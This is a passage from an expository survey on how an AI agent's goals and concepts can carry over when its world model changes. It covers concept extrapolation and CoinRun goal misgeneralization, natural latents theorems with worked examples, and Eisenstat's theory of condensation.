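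Critics say there is no principled way to choose a quarter over any other amount, though de Canson argues that this is no reason to reject catch-alls. For a machine, where the reserve sits may matter more than how large it is. In the coin case, the reserve has to sit inside "tails", and a designer who doesn't know what the machine will discover may not know to put it there.

Even an agent that follows the rule can appear to break it. Schipper imagines an agent that considers several possible sets of beliefs and acts on the most probable one. Suppose it is 90% confident in even odds between two possibilities and 10% confident in odds of two to one. After a discovery, there are many ways to extend the even odds to the new vocabulary. If the agent spreads its 90% evenly over ten of them, each gets 9%, while a single extension of the two-to-one odds keeps the full 10%, so the agent switches to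 two to one. An agent that averaged over all its candidates would avoid this, so the example mainly counts against acting on only the most probable set of beliefs.

There is little experimental evidence about whether people follow the rule. Schipper reports that a 2017 experiment did not reject one of the rule's main assumptions, that attitudes to risk stay the same as awareness grows. But the experiment only added outcomes to lotteries, which is a mild sort of discovery. Pettigrew examined whether the usual arguments for conditionalisation could settle how beliefs should change when awareness grows. Those arguments support the same response to new evidence, but different rules for growing awareness.

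### One concept with several continuations

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Aligned AI, considers it normal for an old concept to have several translations. In the AXRP podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he calls the breakdown of the concepts behind a goal "model splintering" and the extension of those concepts to the new situation "concept extrapolation". Some concepts have one clear successor, but others have several. Temperature, for example, led both to a physical quantity defined by energy and entropy and to the study of how hot or cold things feel.

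Suppose a robot earns a reward for each red object it puts in a bin, and every red object in its training is a cube. Its revised model records shape as well as colour. Let R be the old reward and q(e) the old model's description of a situation e. In Armstrong's formal version, a new reward R* continues the old one if

R*(e) = R(q(e))

in every old situation. A reward for red objects passes this test, and so does a reward for cubes. So does any weighted average of the two, which makes the number of continuations infinite. They disagree only when the robot meets a red ball or a blue cube. Armstrong says that the reward has splintered when reasonably simple continuations disagree in situations that can actually occur. If every red object the robot ever meets is a cube, the extra concept does no harm.

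The simplest continuation of a goal isn't always the right one. If an agent learns its goal from videos of happy people, "produce videos like these" will always fit the training data perfectly. Armstrong believes "make people happy" would be among the next best candidates for an agent with a good world model, but says he hasn't proved it.

New data can at least show which candidates are worth considering. In one of Armstrong's examples, a classifier is trained on images of two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit could also serve as a feature. If the classifier later receives unlabelled images with a zero above a one, they show that the top and bottom digits can differ. Images that combine halves of different digits would make other distinctions relevant.

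An agent with several continuations can ask a person to choose between them, ideally by showing a case where the continuations differ. It can also pursue an average of them, act more cautiously the more they diverge, or try to stay in situations where they agree. All of these approaches depend on the right continuation being among those the agent has.

### Testing concept extrapolation in a video game

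*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a suitable test based on CoinRun, a game in which an agent avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the trained agent often ran past it to the end. Placing the coin randomly in more of the training levels reduced the problem, but designers can do this only if they know in advance which features that occur together in training will occur separately later.

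Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to solve the problem in *CoinRun* without giving the agent any rewards in the new levels. Their agent explored 50 of these levels and saved images from the first 50 steps of each. An algorithm called ACE compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded images from training and produced two candidate goals, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person can then choose between the goals by looking at a typical high-scoring image for each, which provides one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps on its own estimate of the chosen reward.

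They tested each agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE agent that pursues the average of both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after one human choice | 71.70% |

An agent that moves at random often gets the coin by accident, so Armstrong and colleagues measure improvement over the random agent's score. The best agent improves on it by 16.20 percentage points and the standard one by 3.63. They also show the best agent turning back for a coin that the standard agent had passed, which is better evidence that the best agent's goal had changed.

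The result is a real but limited success. The best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the test covered only one game, in which two candidate goals were enough. ACE is proprietary, so outsiders can't examine how it arrived at those two goals. Armstrong and colleagues also don't report results for a standard agent given the same extra practice in the new levels, so practice may explain part of the gain. They say the method could scale to a full solution of the problem, but a single game is little evidence for that. Armstrong was more cautious in the AXRP interview, where he said no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or must fail.

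### Why each method needs a bridge

De Blanc's method, reverse Bayesianism and Armstrong's concept extrapolation all need a connection between the old vocabulary and the new one. De Blanc searches for it by comparing how the two models behave. Reverse Bayesianism assumes the agent already knows which new propositions match the old ones. Armstrong uses old situations that both models can describe, and looks for goals that agree in those situations.

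None of these guarantees that only one connection exists. The mirror-image maps of the corridor fit equally well, Mahtani's two cases need different ratios despite having the same form, and both CoinRun goals fit all the training levels. More data of the same kind wouldn't settle any of these cases. The agent needs more information about what the old concept was for, or a world model that meets the stricter conditions under which a translation provably exists.

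## When a concept is guaranteed to translate into another model

Concepts called natural latents can provably be translated between two models. Wentworth and Lorell consider two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may explain them with different latent variables. Their theorem, published in September 2025, gives the conditions under which Alice, who cannot inspect Bob's variable, can be sure that anyone who knows its value could work out the value of hers.

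*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, calls natural latents a first answer to whether models that make the same predictions must have variables that can be translated into each other. It mentions condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of how concepts organise information, as another approach to the same question.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theorem concerns two parts of the data, X₁ and X₂, such as two photographs of the same table. A latent variable Λ mediates between them if

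P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

This means that once you know Λ, seeing X₁ doesn't help you predict X₂. For example, if you keep rolling a die with an unknown bias, the bias mediates between the rolls. Early rolls help you predict later ones only because they are evidence about the bias.

A latent variable is redundant if you can work it out from either part of the data alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

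The colour of a bicycle is roughly redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because any one patch shows the colour.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone. A complete record of X₁ and X₂ mediates between them, and a constant is redundant because it can be determined without any data. A natural latent satisfies both conditions, so it contains everything X₁ and X₂ share and nothing else.

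*A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* gives the example of a field of tall yellow sunflowers and short red tulips. Height and colour are strongly related across the whole field, but not within either species. You can also tell the species from either measurement alone. Species is therefore a natural latent for height and colour in this field.

### Why a translation must exist

Suppose Bob's variable Λ mediates between X₁ and X₂, and Alice's variable Λ′ is redundant. Wentworth and Lorell's intuition is that information can get from X₁ to X₂ only through Λ. Λ′ can be recovered from either X₁ or X₂ alone, so its information must have passed through Λ, and Λ must contain it.

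*Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a short proof. Let H(Y | X) be the average number of bits needed to tell Y to someone who knows X. Let I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) be the number of bits that X₁ and X₂ still share from the point of view of someone who knows Λ. The proof amounts to the inequality

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

To see why it holds, consider someone who knows Λ and is then shown X₁. Their remaining uncertainty about Λ′ is at most H(Λ′ | X₁). Anything they learned about Λ′ from X₁ is either information that X₁ shares with X₂, which the first term covers, or information about Λ′ that X₂ leaves open, which the last term covers. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, all three terms on the right are zero, so Bob's variable determines Alice's.

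Alice can't get this guarantee without redundancy. Bob may use any variable that mediates, including X₁, because once X₁ is known, X₂ adds no information about it. X₂ also mediates, for the same reason. For the guarantee to hold whichever mediator Bob uses, Alice must be able to compute her variable from X₁ alone and from X₂ alone, which is what redundancy means.

Wentworth and Lorell also require Alice's variable to mediate. Otherwise she could use a constant, which translates into every model but carries no information. With this requirement, her variable is guaranteed to translate if and only if it is a natural latent. If Bob's variable is also a natural latent, each determines the other, so they differ only in the labels of their values.

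The two models of the block robot, one that counts the blocks in each pile and one that tracks each block's identity, illustrate both outcomes. Suppose two cameras photograph the table at the same moment, and the pictures have only the arrangement of the blocks in common. The arrangement is then a natural latent, so the identity-tracking model must contain it, and you can recover it by ignoring which block is which. But "block A is on the left" isn't redundant, because the blocks look alike in both pictures. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that this concept translates into the counting model, and no translation exists.

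### An exact case with three bits

Let A, B and C be independent fair bits (think of three coin flips), and let

X₁ = (A, B) and X₂ = (A, C).

The two parts, X₁ and X₂, share one bit, A. You can read A from either part, and once you know it, only B is left in one part and C in the other, which are unrelated. A is therefore a natural latent, and any variable that explains the link between the parts must contain A.

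Bob could use the pair (A, B), which mediates but includes a bit he doesn't need. He couldn't use B alone, because X₁ and X₂ would still share A. He also couldn't use a variable that records only whether A and B match, because someone who knew they matched could still learn A from X₁ and use it to predict half of X₂.

Bob could also use 1 − A, which contains the same information as A with the labels reversed. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but Alice still has to find out that his 1 means her 0.

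The shared part doesn't have to be most of the data. In a longer version of this example, two strings of 2k random bits share their first k bits but are otherwise unrelated. Those first k bits are an exact natural latent, even though they make up only half of each string.

### A copy with errors

Let X₁ be a fair bit, and let X₂ be a copy of it that is wrong one time in ten. Knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so they share about 0.53 bits of information, but they have no exact natural latent.

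The reason is that all four combinations of X₁ and X₂ sometimes occur. If f₁(X₁) always equals f₂(X₂), then f₁(0), f₁(1), f₂(0) and f₂(1) must all be equal. So the only redundant variable is a constant, which can't explain why the bits usually agree.

*Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* (Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, 2026) gives general formulas for the errors of a constant and of a copy of X₁ or X₂. The table applies these formulas to this case and adds a fourth candidate, a hidden fair bit that X₁ and X₂ each copy with an error rate of about 5.3%. All figures in the table are in bits.

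| Latent variable | Sharing left unexplained | Uncertainty given X₁ | Uncertainty given X₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 | 0 | 0 |
| X₁ | 0 | 0 | 0.47 |
| X₂ | 0 | 0.47 | 0 |
| A hidden common cause | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The last three candidates correspond to three explanations of the same data. In one, X₁ causes X₂; in another, X₂ causes X₁; and in the third, something else causes both. All three predict the same frequencies, but if Alice uses X₁ and Bob uses X₂, the best translation from X₂ to X₁ is wrong 10% of the time.

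### Small errors

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that most interesting natural latents are only approximate. The inequality covers these too. If Bob's variable leaves at most ε_med bits of sharing unexplained, and each part of the data leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's variable, then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

If the copy in the last example were wrong one time in 1,000 instead of one in ten, X₁ would be a good approximate natural latent, with an error of about 0.011 bits.

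The paper's example is a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Someone flips it in two batches of 1,000. Alice's variable is the side that came up more often in the first batch, and Bob's is the coin's bias. The bias mediates exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The second batch almost always reveals the first batch's majority side, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then limits the uncertainty about Alice's variable, given Bob's, to about 0.12 bits.

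Most of the uncertainty comes from nearly fair coins. With 1,000 flips, the estimate of the bias is accurate to about 0.03 in either direction. About 6% of possible biases are that close to one half, and for those the winner is nearly unpredictable, which adds about 1 bit of uncertainty. This gives roughly 0.06 bits on average, close to the exact figure.

The first batch determines its own majority exactly, so only one of the two redundancy errors counts, and the bound tightens to 0.058 bits. For a yes-or-no variable, the best guess from Bob's variable is then wrong less than 3% of the time.

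The number of parts also matters, because the paper's error bound grows with it. Treating 1,000 rolls of a die as 1,000 separate observations gives a poor bound, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating them as two groups of 500. They also expect natural latents to exist where one property lasts and everything else gets scrambled. For example, different tables might have different numbers of blocks. If the robot made many random moves between two photographs of the same table, the number of blocks would be almost the only thing the two photographs had in common.

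Since these errors are averages, a low upper bound doesn't rule out rare but important failures. If Alice's and Bob's concepts of a strawberry disagree about one fruit in 10,000, the error is at most about 0.0015 bits, even if that fruit is poisonous.

### Latents that the data do not determine

Redundancy requires each part of the data to determine the latent variable, but many useful variables don't meet that standard. In an example from the discussion of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), the temperature affects whether your mirror fogs up and whether you get goose pimples. You can't work out the exact temperature from either one, but once you have seen the mirror, checking your skin may add almost nothing to what you know about the temperature, and vice versa.

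A variable like this is a stochastic natural latent. It still has to mediate, but the redundancy condition is weaker:

I(Λ; X₁ | X₂) ≈ 0 and I(Λ; X₂ | X₁) ≈ 0.

The original kind of natural latent is called deterministic. Stochastic natural latents are easier to test for in a dataset, by looking for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. But they give a weaker guarantee of translation, so Wentworth and Lorell wanted to show that wherever a good stochastic natural latent exists, a good deterministic one does too. In the mirror example, the deterministic variable would be roughly whether the mirror fogs at that temperature.

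They published a proof in August 2025, but Harwood and Gillen found a fatal flaw in it. In *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, Lorell (2026) then used language models to produce a new proof, which the proof checker Lean has verified. The new proof shows that for any two observations with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. It also covers a separate formal statement of the conjecture written by another researcher.

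Contributors to the discussion soon reduced C to 698 and then to 96. They also extended the result to any number of observations, with a bound that depends on that number. Harwood and Gillen had found numerically that the worst ratio for two binary variables was about 1.82. According to a later result, the constant must be at least 1.948.

The theorem is more useful the smaller C is. To guarantee a deterministic latent with a total error of 0.1 bits, you would need a stochastic latent with an error of about 0.00006 bits if C is 1,771, or 0.001 bits if C is 96. If C turned out to be 2, an error of 0.05 bits would be enough.

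The noisy copy also shows why the theorem adds the errors. A stochastic latent that reveals X₁ with probability 1% and is otherwise blank explains slightly more of the sharing than a constant latent does, and its redundancy error is only about 0.005 bits. Any deterministic latent that explains at least as much has a redundancy error of at least 0.47 bits, about 100 times as large. Lowering the 1% increases this ratio without limit, so no constant factor could bound it if the deterministic latent had to match the stochastic one exactly on mediation.

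### Water and H₂O

The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations. This seriously limits its use for studying how a vocabulary changes, because the most important changes usually come with new predictions.

People had a concept of water long before they knew it was H₂O, and most of us would say it is the same concept now. But the discovery changed what people expect to see. A chemist expects an electric current to split water into two gases, with about twice as much hydrogen as oxygen by volume, while someone who thinks water is an element doesn't. The two models predict different observations, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the old concept translates into the new model.

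Wentworth and Lorell's partial answer is that the two models need to agree only about the observations in X₁ and X₂. If chemistry left people's predictions about rain and rivers unchanged, an old concept of water that was a natural latent for those observations would survive. They suggest scientists could use this to check whether a concept is likely to carry over into future theories.

The robot that learned to tell real strawberries from wax ones by weight is a small example. Suppose half the strawberries are real and the robot weighs the same one twice. The old model, which treats each reading as random, gives two heavy readings a probability of ¼, while the new one gives them ½. The models disagree, so the theorem doesn't apply. But if the robot records only whether each reading is zero, the models agree. "There is something in the bowl" is then a natural latent, so the new model must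 contain this coarse concept, which covers both real and wax strawberries.

### When predictions are almost the same

A more general solution would be a theorem for models whose predictions are only close. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample to the obvious version. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are each a million random bits. Alice is almost sure that X₂ is a copy of X₁, and Bob is almost sure that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰.

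Alice's natural latent is the whole million-bit string, and Bob's is a constant. Each is natural to within about a billionth of a bit under its owner's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million bits.

A reader could reasonably object that Alice's and Bob's predictions aren't close in any ordinary sense. Fifty bits of evidence would convince either of them to adopt the other's view, and one look at the data would provide that much. Commenters on the post also question whether natural latents should survive such a switch. A short paper reporting a decisive experiment can reasonably overturn a scientist's whole way of modelling the brain. One commenter suggests that a realistic learner would keep "copied" and "unrelated" as separate hypotheses, each with its own latents,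 instead of looking for one latent that fits the mixture.

As a fix, the post also proposes using a resampled version of the data as the latent, with each part redrawn given the other parts. Alice's and Bob's latents still differ by about a million bits, but what each value implies about the data differs by at most about 100 bits. A general bound exists for this method, but it gets worse as the number of variables grows.

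*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) offers another partial solution, for someone who combines several models in a weighted average. In its example, the models predict share prices and the latent is the state of the market. If the latent stays natural whatever the weights, it is also natural under each model separately. A learner that kept its old model alongside the new one could use this to check which concepts work in both. The test would fail if one of the models produced random prices.

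### A version based on shortest programs

*A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) replaces probabilities with the lengths of computer programs. It tries to explain how a customer can point to an unfamiliar drink, ask for "one of those", and get the right drink from a bartender who has seen only that one gesture.

The data are now two particular strings, x₁ and x₂, and a latent is a string that helps to describe them. A latent mediates if, together with one extra string for each observation, it gives nearly the shortest possible description of all the data. It is redundant if, for each observation separately, it gives nearly the shortest possible description when combined with one extra string. The theorem is that a short program can compute any redundant latent from any mediating one.

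Suppose a, b and c are unrelated random strings of 1,000 bits each, x₁ is a followed by b, and x₂ is a followed by c. The shortest description of both observations takes about 3,000 bits, and listing a, b and c is one such description. The shortest description of x₁ alone takes about 2,000 bits, and listing a and b is one such description. The same holds for x₂ with a and c. So a is a natural latent, as A was in the three-bit example.

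This version doesn't require the customer and the bartender to have the same probabilities. In the discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, one of them says this version is robust to approximate agreement in a way the original is not. But both people must have seen the same drinks, must divide the scene into individual drinks in the same way, and must measure program length on the same idealised computer. They must also have found nearly the shortest descriptions, which no program can do in general.

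The theorem therefore only partly answers the water problem. It would apply to a set of observations that the old and new concepts both describe almost as briefly as possible. Once the data include experiments that split water into gases, the old concept no longer describes them that briefly, so the theorem no longer applies to it.

### How the data are divided

Alice and Bob also have to divide the data the same way, because a different division can change which variables are natural latents. In the three-bit example, the data consist of A, B, a second copy of A, and C. If Bob puts both copies of A in one part and B and C in the other, the two parts are unrelated. A constant is then a natural latent, so Bob's model does not need A to explain any link between the parts.

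The theorem assumes that the division into objects or moments is given. A learner that starts from raw pixels has to find one first, even though the division may seem obvious to people looking at a table. Ruthenis ran into this problem with gliders and newspapers.

Whether a definition is natural also depends on the choice of data. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* points out that a model that defines tulips as short red flowers would have to change its definition if someone painted every tulip blue.

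Bob's variable must also explain everything that links the two parts, and in many neural networks the variable people inspect doesn't do this. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) describes world models in which the latent state is only one of several routes from past observations to predictions. If the network can access past observations directly, it can predict perfectly while its latent state contains nothing useful. Alice's concept would still be in the information the network uses, but it might not be in the latent state.

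*Textual Belief States* addresses this with a training method that forces all the information used for prediction through a written description of the current state. Some older world models with continuous latent states enforce the same restriction through their design. Either kind of network is a better candidate for Bob's role, but the restriction guarantees only that the description or latent state mediates between the past and the future, not between arbitrary parts of the data.

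### Finding the translation

Even when all the assumptions hold, the theorem proves only that a translation exists. It doesn't give a procedure for finding natural latents in a network with billions of parameters or for matching them to words. The search can be hard even in tiny cases. Harwood and Gillen found that their optimiser often got stuck on suboptimal solutions when each variable had just three possible values.

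The translation may also be impractical to compute. For example, Bob could store A in encrypted form. His variable would still determine Alice's, but she would have to break the encryption to read it. The theorem allows the translation to be any function, however complicated, so a simple probe may fail to find a translation that is guaranteed to exist.

When asked about applications to AI safety, one author replied that anyone trying to apply the work directly to large language models is "probably very deeply confused" about natural abstractions and language. The authors plan to develop the underlying theory of agents first, so the theorem still lacks a practical test on the systems where people most want translations.

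In principle, the theorem could be useful even if the machine's variable met only the mediation condition and the person's concept met only the redundancy condition. A commenter points out that the machine could then gather evidence about future observations, and the person could read the concept off the machine's variable without seeing those observations. But the commenter adds that people often care about things that ordinary sensors don't come close to determining. For example, photographs of a strawberry may not show whether it is safe to eat.

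Other human concepts depend on a particular culture. *A Visual Guide to Natural Latents* contrasts tulips with "things that are polite to do in Victorian society", a category an outsider couldn't pick up from a few examples. No one knows how many human concepts are more like tulips than like Victorian manners. A reader who reviewed an earlier post by Wentworth and Lorell listed a related open question: which environments and learners produce many natural latents? The reader also asked for a theorem about which parts of a model survive as more data arrive.

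## Organising information into separate, retrievable concepts

A natural latent is a single variable that captures what several parts of the data have in common. But a world model's vocabulary contains many concepts, each relevant to only some questions. To decide whether to pick up block B, a robot needs to know whether anything is on top of it, but not how many blocks are in the far pile. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) describes how to divide information among many variables so that answering each question requires as little of it as possible. Under certain conditions, two learners that do this well must end up with corresponding variables.

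### An information desk with tagged notebooks

Ordinary compression makes the record of a whole dataset as short as possible. *Condensation* (Abram Demski, 2025) gives the example of a diary of the birds at a feeder. If most are starlings, the diarist can save ink by naming only the other species. A computer could compress the diary much further, but the result would probably be a jumble of 1s and 0s that a reader must unpack in full to look up a single bird. The shortest program that prints the diary can be just as unreadable.

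Demski explains Eisenstat's alternative by imagining an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a known list, all at once. The answers are in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook tagged with at least one of the visitor's questions. The aim is to minimise the amount of text fetched, ignoring the storage and thinking required.

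A notebook on differential equations, for example, could have tags for both fluid mechanics and population dynamics. Copying its contents into a separate notebook for each subject would make no difference to a question about one subject, but a question about both would retrieve the same material twice.

In the earlier example with three fair bits, let the first question ask for A and B and the second for A and C. The table shows exactly how many bits the clerk fetches.

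| Arrangement | First question only | Second question only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C in one notebook | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One notebook per question, with A copied into both | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| A in a shared notebook, B and C in their own | 2 | 2 | 3 |

One big notebook stores the three random bits in the shortest possible record, but a visitor with a single question has to read a bit they don't need. Giving A its own notebook is best for every visitor, so the choice doesn't depend on how often people ask each question.

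### How the theory scores a vocabulary

Eisenstat's paper uses random variables instead of notebooks. The given variables X₁, …, Xₙ are the answers to the questions, and the latent variables are the contents of the notebooks. The contribution relation, like the tags, records which latents help to determine which givens. Y_S denotes the latent that contributes to exactly the givens in S. Each given must be computable from the latents that contribute to it.

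If a visitor asks the set of questions Q, the simple score adds up the entropy of every latent the clerk fetches:

simple(Q) = Σ H(Y_S), for all S that overlap Q.

Entropy, H, is the average number of bits needed to state a variable's value. The simple score is often too pessimistic. Whenever the clerk fetches Y_S, they also fetch every latent whose tags include all of S and more, so the text of Y_S can use shorthand that those notebooks explain. The conditioned score takes this into account:

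conditioned(Q) = Σ H(Y_S | all Y_T with T ⊋ S), for all S that overlap Q.

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin and flips it ten times, and the ten results are the observed variables. Recording each flip separately takes 10 bits. Adding a variable for the kind of coin raises the simple score to 11 bits, because that variable takes one bit to record. It lowers the conditioned score to about 5.7 bits, because each flip takes only 0.47 bits on average once the kind of coin is known.

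Neither score can be lower than H(X_Q), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if the conditioned score equals H(X_Q) for every set of questions. The shared notebook for A meets this standard, but the notebook for the kind of coin doesn't, because a visitor who asks about a single flip has to fetch 1.47 bits for an answer with 1 bit of entropy.

### Two switches and a lamp

Some sets of questions have no perfect condensation. Suppose a stairway lamp has two switches, A and B, and is on exactly when they are in different positions. The three questions are whether A is up, whether B is up, and whether the lamp is on (A xor B). If the switches are independent and each is equally likely to be up or down, each answer gives 1 bit of information. Any two answers give 2 bits and determine the third, so all three together also give 2 bits.

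In a perfect condensation, a visitor who adds the lamp question to the two switch questions would not have to read anything extra. Any notebook tagged only with the lamp question must therefore be empty. Any notebook tagged with only one of the switch questions must also be empty, for the same reason.

A visitor who asks all three questions should retrieve 1 bit more than one who asks only about switch A. That bit must come from the notebooks without A's tag. Of these, only the notebook shared by B and the lamp can contain anything, so it must hold 1 bit. By the same reasoning, the notebooks shared by the other two pairs must also hold 1 bit each. A visitor with all three questions would fetch all three notebooks, which hold 3 bits in total, but the answers contain only 2 bits. For the total to be 2 bits, the notebook tagged with all three questions would have to contain −1 bits.

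Demski attributes such failures to the fact that interaction information, a measure of what three or more variables have in common, can be negative. One imperfect arrangement puts A in a notebook with all three tags and B in a notebook tagged with B and the lamp. Someone who asks only about B or only about the lamp then has to read 1 bit more than necessary. But a learner could equally well put B or the lamp's state in the notebook with all three tags, so two learners could reasonably choose different basic concepts.

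### When two vocabularies must correspond

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a perfect condensation of the same givens. Eisenstat proved that, for any set of questions S, all of Alice's latents whose tags include every question in S together determine Bob's corresponding latents, and vice versa.

The theorem has to compare bundles of latents because single latents may not match. In the three-bit example, Alice could write B in the notebook for the first question, while Bob writes whether A and B are equal. Both condensations are perfect, but knowing what is in one of these notebooks doesn't help you guess what is in the other. They become equivalent only when Alice and Bob also read A in their shared notebooks. Someone who compared the two vocabularies one concept at a time would wrongly conclude that part of Bob's had no counterpart in Alice's.

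The theorem follows from two consequences of a perfect score. First, each answer determines every latent that contributes to it, because otherwise the clerk would have fetched something unnecessary. Second, Bob's latents for one question are independent of his latents for another, given the latents that contribute to both. Bob's shared latents therefore mediate between the two answers, and either answer alone determines Alice's shared latents. These are the mediation and redundancy conditions of Wentworth and Lorell, so Bob's shared latents must determine Alice's. Adding one question at a time extends the argument to larger sets.

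Work from 2026 made the connection between condensation and natural latents precise by showing that any exact natural latent yields a perfect condensation. In this condensation, the latent contributes to every observation, and each observation also has its own notebook. The natural latent theorem is therefore a special case of Eisenstat's theorem.

Condensation also covers data that have no natural latent. Suppose two photographs show the same table and a third shows a different table in the same room. All three reveal the lighting, and the first two also reveal how the blocks on the shared table are arranged. A natural latent for all three photographs would have to include the arrangement, to explain what the first two have in common, but the third does not reveal it. A condensation tags the lighting with all three photographs and the arrangement with the first two. Together, the lighting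 and the arrangement form a weaker kind of natural latent, which can be recovered from any two of the three photographs.

### Condensations that are only nearly perfect

Most data won't meet the conditions exactly, since even the bag of coins doesn't. Eisenstat's paper has a more general theorem that bounds how much uncertainty about Alice's latents remains once Bob's are known. The bound loosens as their latents depart from the required independence. Information may also have spread into neighbouring concepts, so recovering one of Alice's latents may take a somewhat larger set of Bob's.

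Eisenstat (2026), in *Research directions in condensation*, proposes conditions under which the general theorem gives a useful answer. An almost perfect condensation has a limited number of latents, and each can be approximately recovered from any set of observations that includes more than k of those it contributes to. Groups of latents are also nearly independent once you know what they share. The condensation is well separated if, for any two latents, at least one contributes to more than k observations that the other doesn't contribute to, with an exception for latents that contribute to a single observation.

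If Alice's and Bob's condensations are both almost perfect and well separated, their latents match one to one. If only Alice's is well separated, Bob's latents fall into groups that match hers. If neither is well separated, each latent is still determined by a small set of the other person's latents. Eisenstat sketches these results without full proofs. In the abstract of a later talk, *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, Eisenstat (2026) announces a proof that latents are approximately unique if they differ in which observations they contribute to.

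Eisenstat's example uses dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of rolling two of the dice. A learner can infer little about either die from a single sum, but can estimate each bias well after seeing enough sums in which each die is paired with different dice. If no two dice contribute to nearly the same observations, another learner who summarises the sums well should also end up with one variable per die. Eisenstat calls this example somewhat artificial and wants better ones.

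A random walk shows how the one-to-one match can fail. Suppose an object moves up or down by one unit at each step, with equal probability. Alice records its position halfway through the walk, then halfway through each half, and so on. Bob divides the walk at different times. Both vocabularies satisfy the independence condition exactly, but Alice's "position at step 500" may have no single counterpart in Bob's, although a few of his finer variables together give a good estimate of it. In a case like this, a person could translate a concept into the model's vocabulary but would find no single part of the model that represents it.

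These conditions no longer mention the cost of answering questions, and Eisenstat asked how they relate to the original scores. A 2026 result supplies much of the answer by splitting the excess cost into two parts that are never negative:

conditioned(Q) − H(X_Q) = D_KL( P(Y_Q) ‖ ∏ P(Y_S | Y_T, T ⊋ S) ) + H(Y_Q | X_Q).

Y_Q stands for all the latents the clerk fetches. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures dependence between latents that the arrangement of tags doesn't account for, and the last term measures information the clerk fetched that can't be recovered from the answers. For the ten coin flips, the divergence is zero and the last term is about 0.003 bits, because you can almost always tell from ten flips which kind of coin it is. For a single flip, the last term is 0.47 bits.

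If the total is small, both parts must be small, so a low score guarantees that the independence and recovery conditions hold. A low score doesn't limit the number of latents. Proving the converse, that the conditions imply a low score, requires a stronger version of the recovery condition.

### Symbols as local relevance

Demski uses condensation to explain what makes a representation "symbolic". In a symbolic representation, a small part is enough to answer a typical question, a property Demski calls local relevance. For example, you can tell that a number is negative from its minus sign, and find a person's age from one line on an identity card. Judging the mood of a party, however, takes many small cues from all over the room. Information in a neural network's internal activity is often spread out in a similar way.

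Pure compression tends to destroy local relevance. Suppose a weather record lists each day as sunny, cloudy or rainy. If half the days are sunny and the rest are evenly divided between cloudy and rainy, the codes 0, 10 and 11 are as short as possible on average, and each day keeps its own code. If all three are equally common, the same codes average 1.67 bits a day, compared with a theoretical minimum of about 1.58. Encoding five days together reduces the average to 1.6 bits a day, because the 243 possible sequences fit into 8 bits. But this mixes the days together, so someone who wants Tuesday's weather may have to decode the whole block.

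Using whole bits is also a problem for the notebook version of condensation. A clerk recording one coin flip has to write a full 1 or 0 however biased the coin is, so a separate notebook for the bias seems to save nothing. Demski suggests counting some symbols as shorter than others, just as a common digit like 1 takes a single stroke in handwriting. With three equally likely kinds of weather, each symbol would count as log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, and each day could be encoded separately. Demski hasn't worked out this version in full.

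Local relevance describes only part of what a symbol does. The predicate clear(B) is locally relevant because a planner can look it up without reading the rest of the state, but the planner also has to combine it with holding(A) in a rule. Condensation explains why storing "clear" separately is useful, but not how concepts combine, and Demski acknowledges that it has yet to clarify anything like grammar.

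### New latents and new questions

Condensation can formally represent vocabulary growth because it allows latents that can't be defined in terms of the givens. A given is a function on some set of possible worlds, while a latent may be a function on a larger set in which each old world has several versions. For example, if the old worlds specify only how the coin landed, ten heads in a row is a single world. Adding a latent for which of two kinds of coin was flipped splits that world in two. Demski says such an addition can expand our language by postulating more to reality than we previously understood.

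This goes beyond the logical agent of Crespo-Fernández and colleagues, which could invent only predicates that it could define from those it already had. But in a perfect condensation, every answer determines all the latents that contribute to it, so each latent can be defined from the givens. A new concept that can't be defined from the givens is therefore possible only in an imperfect condensation. The correspondence theorem is most informative when such a concept can almost be defined from many observations together. For example, the kind of coin can't be defined exactly in terms of the flips, but "mostly heads" is nearly always right.

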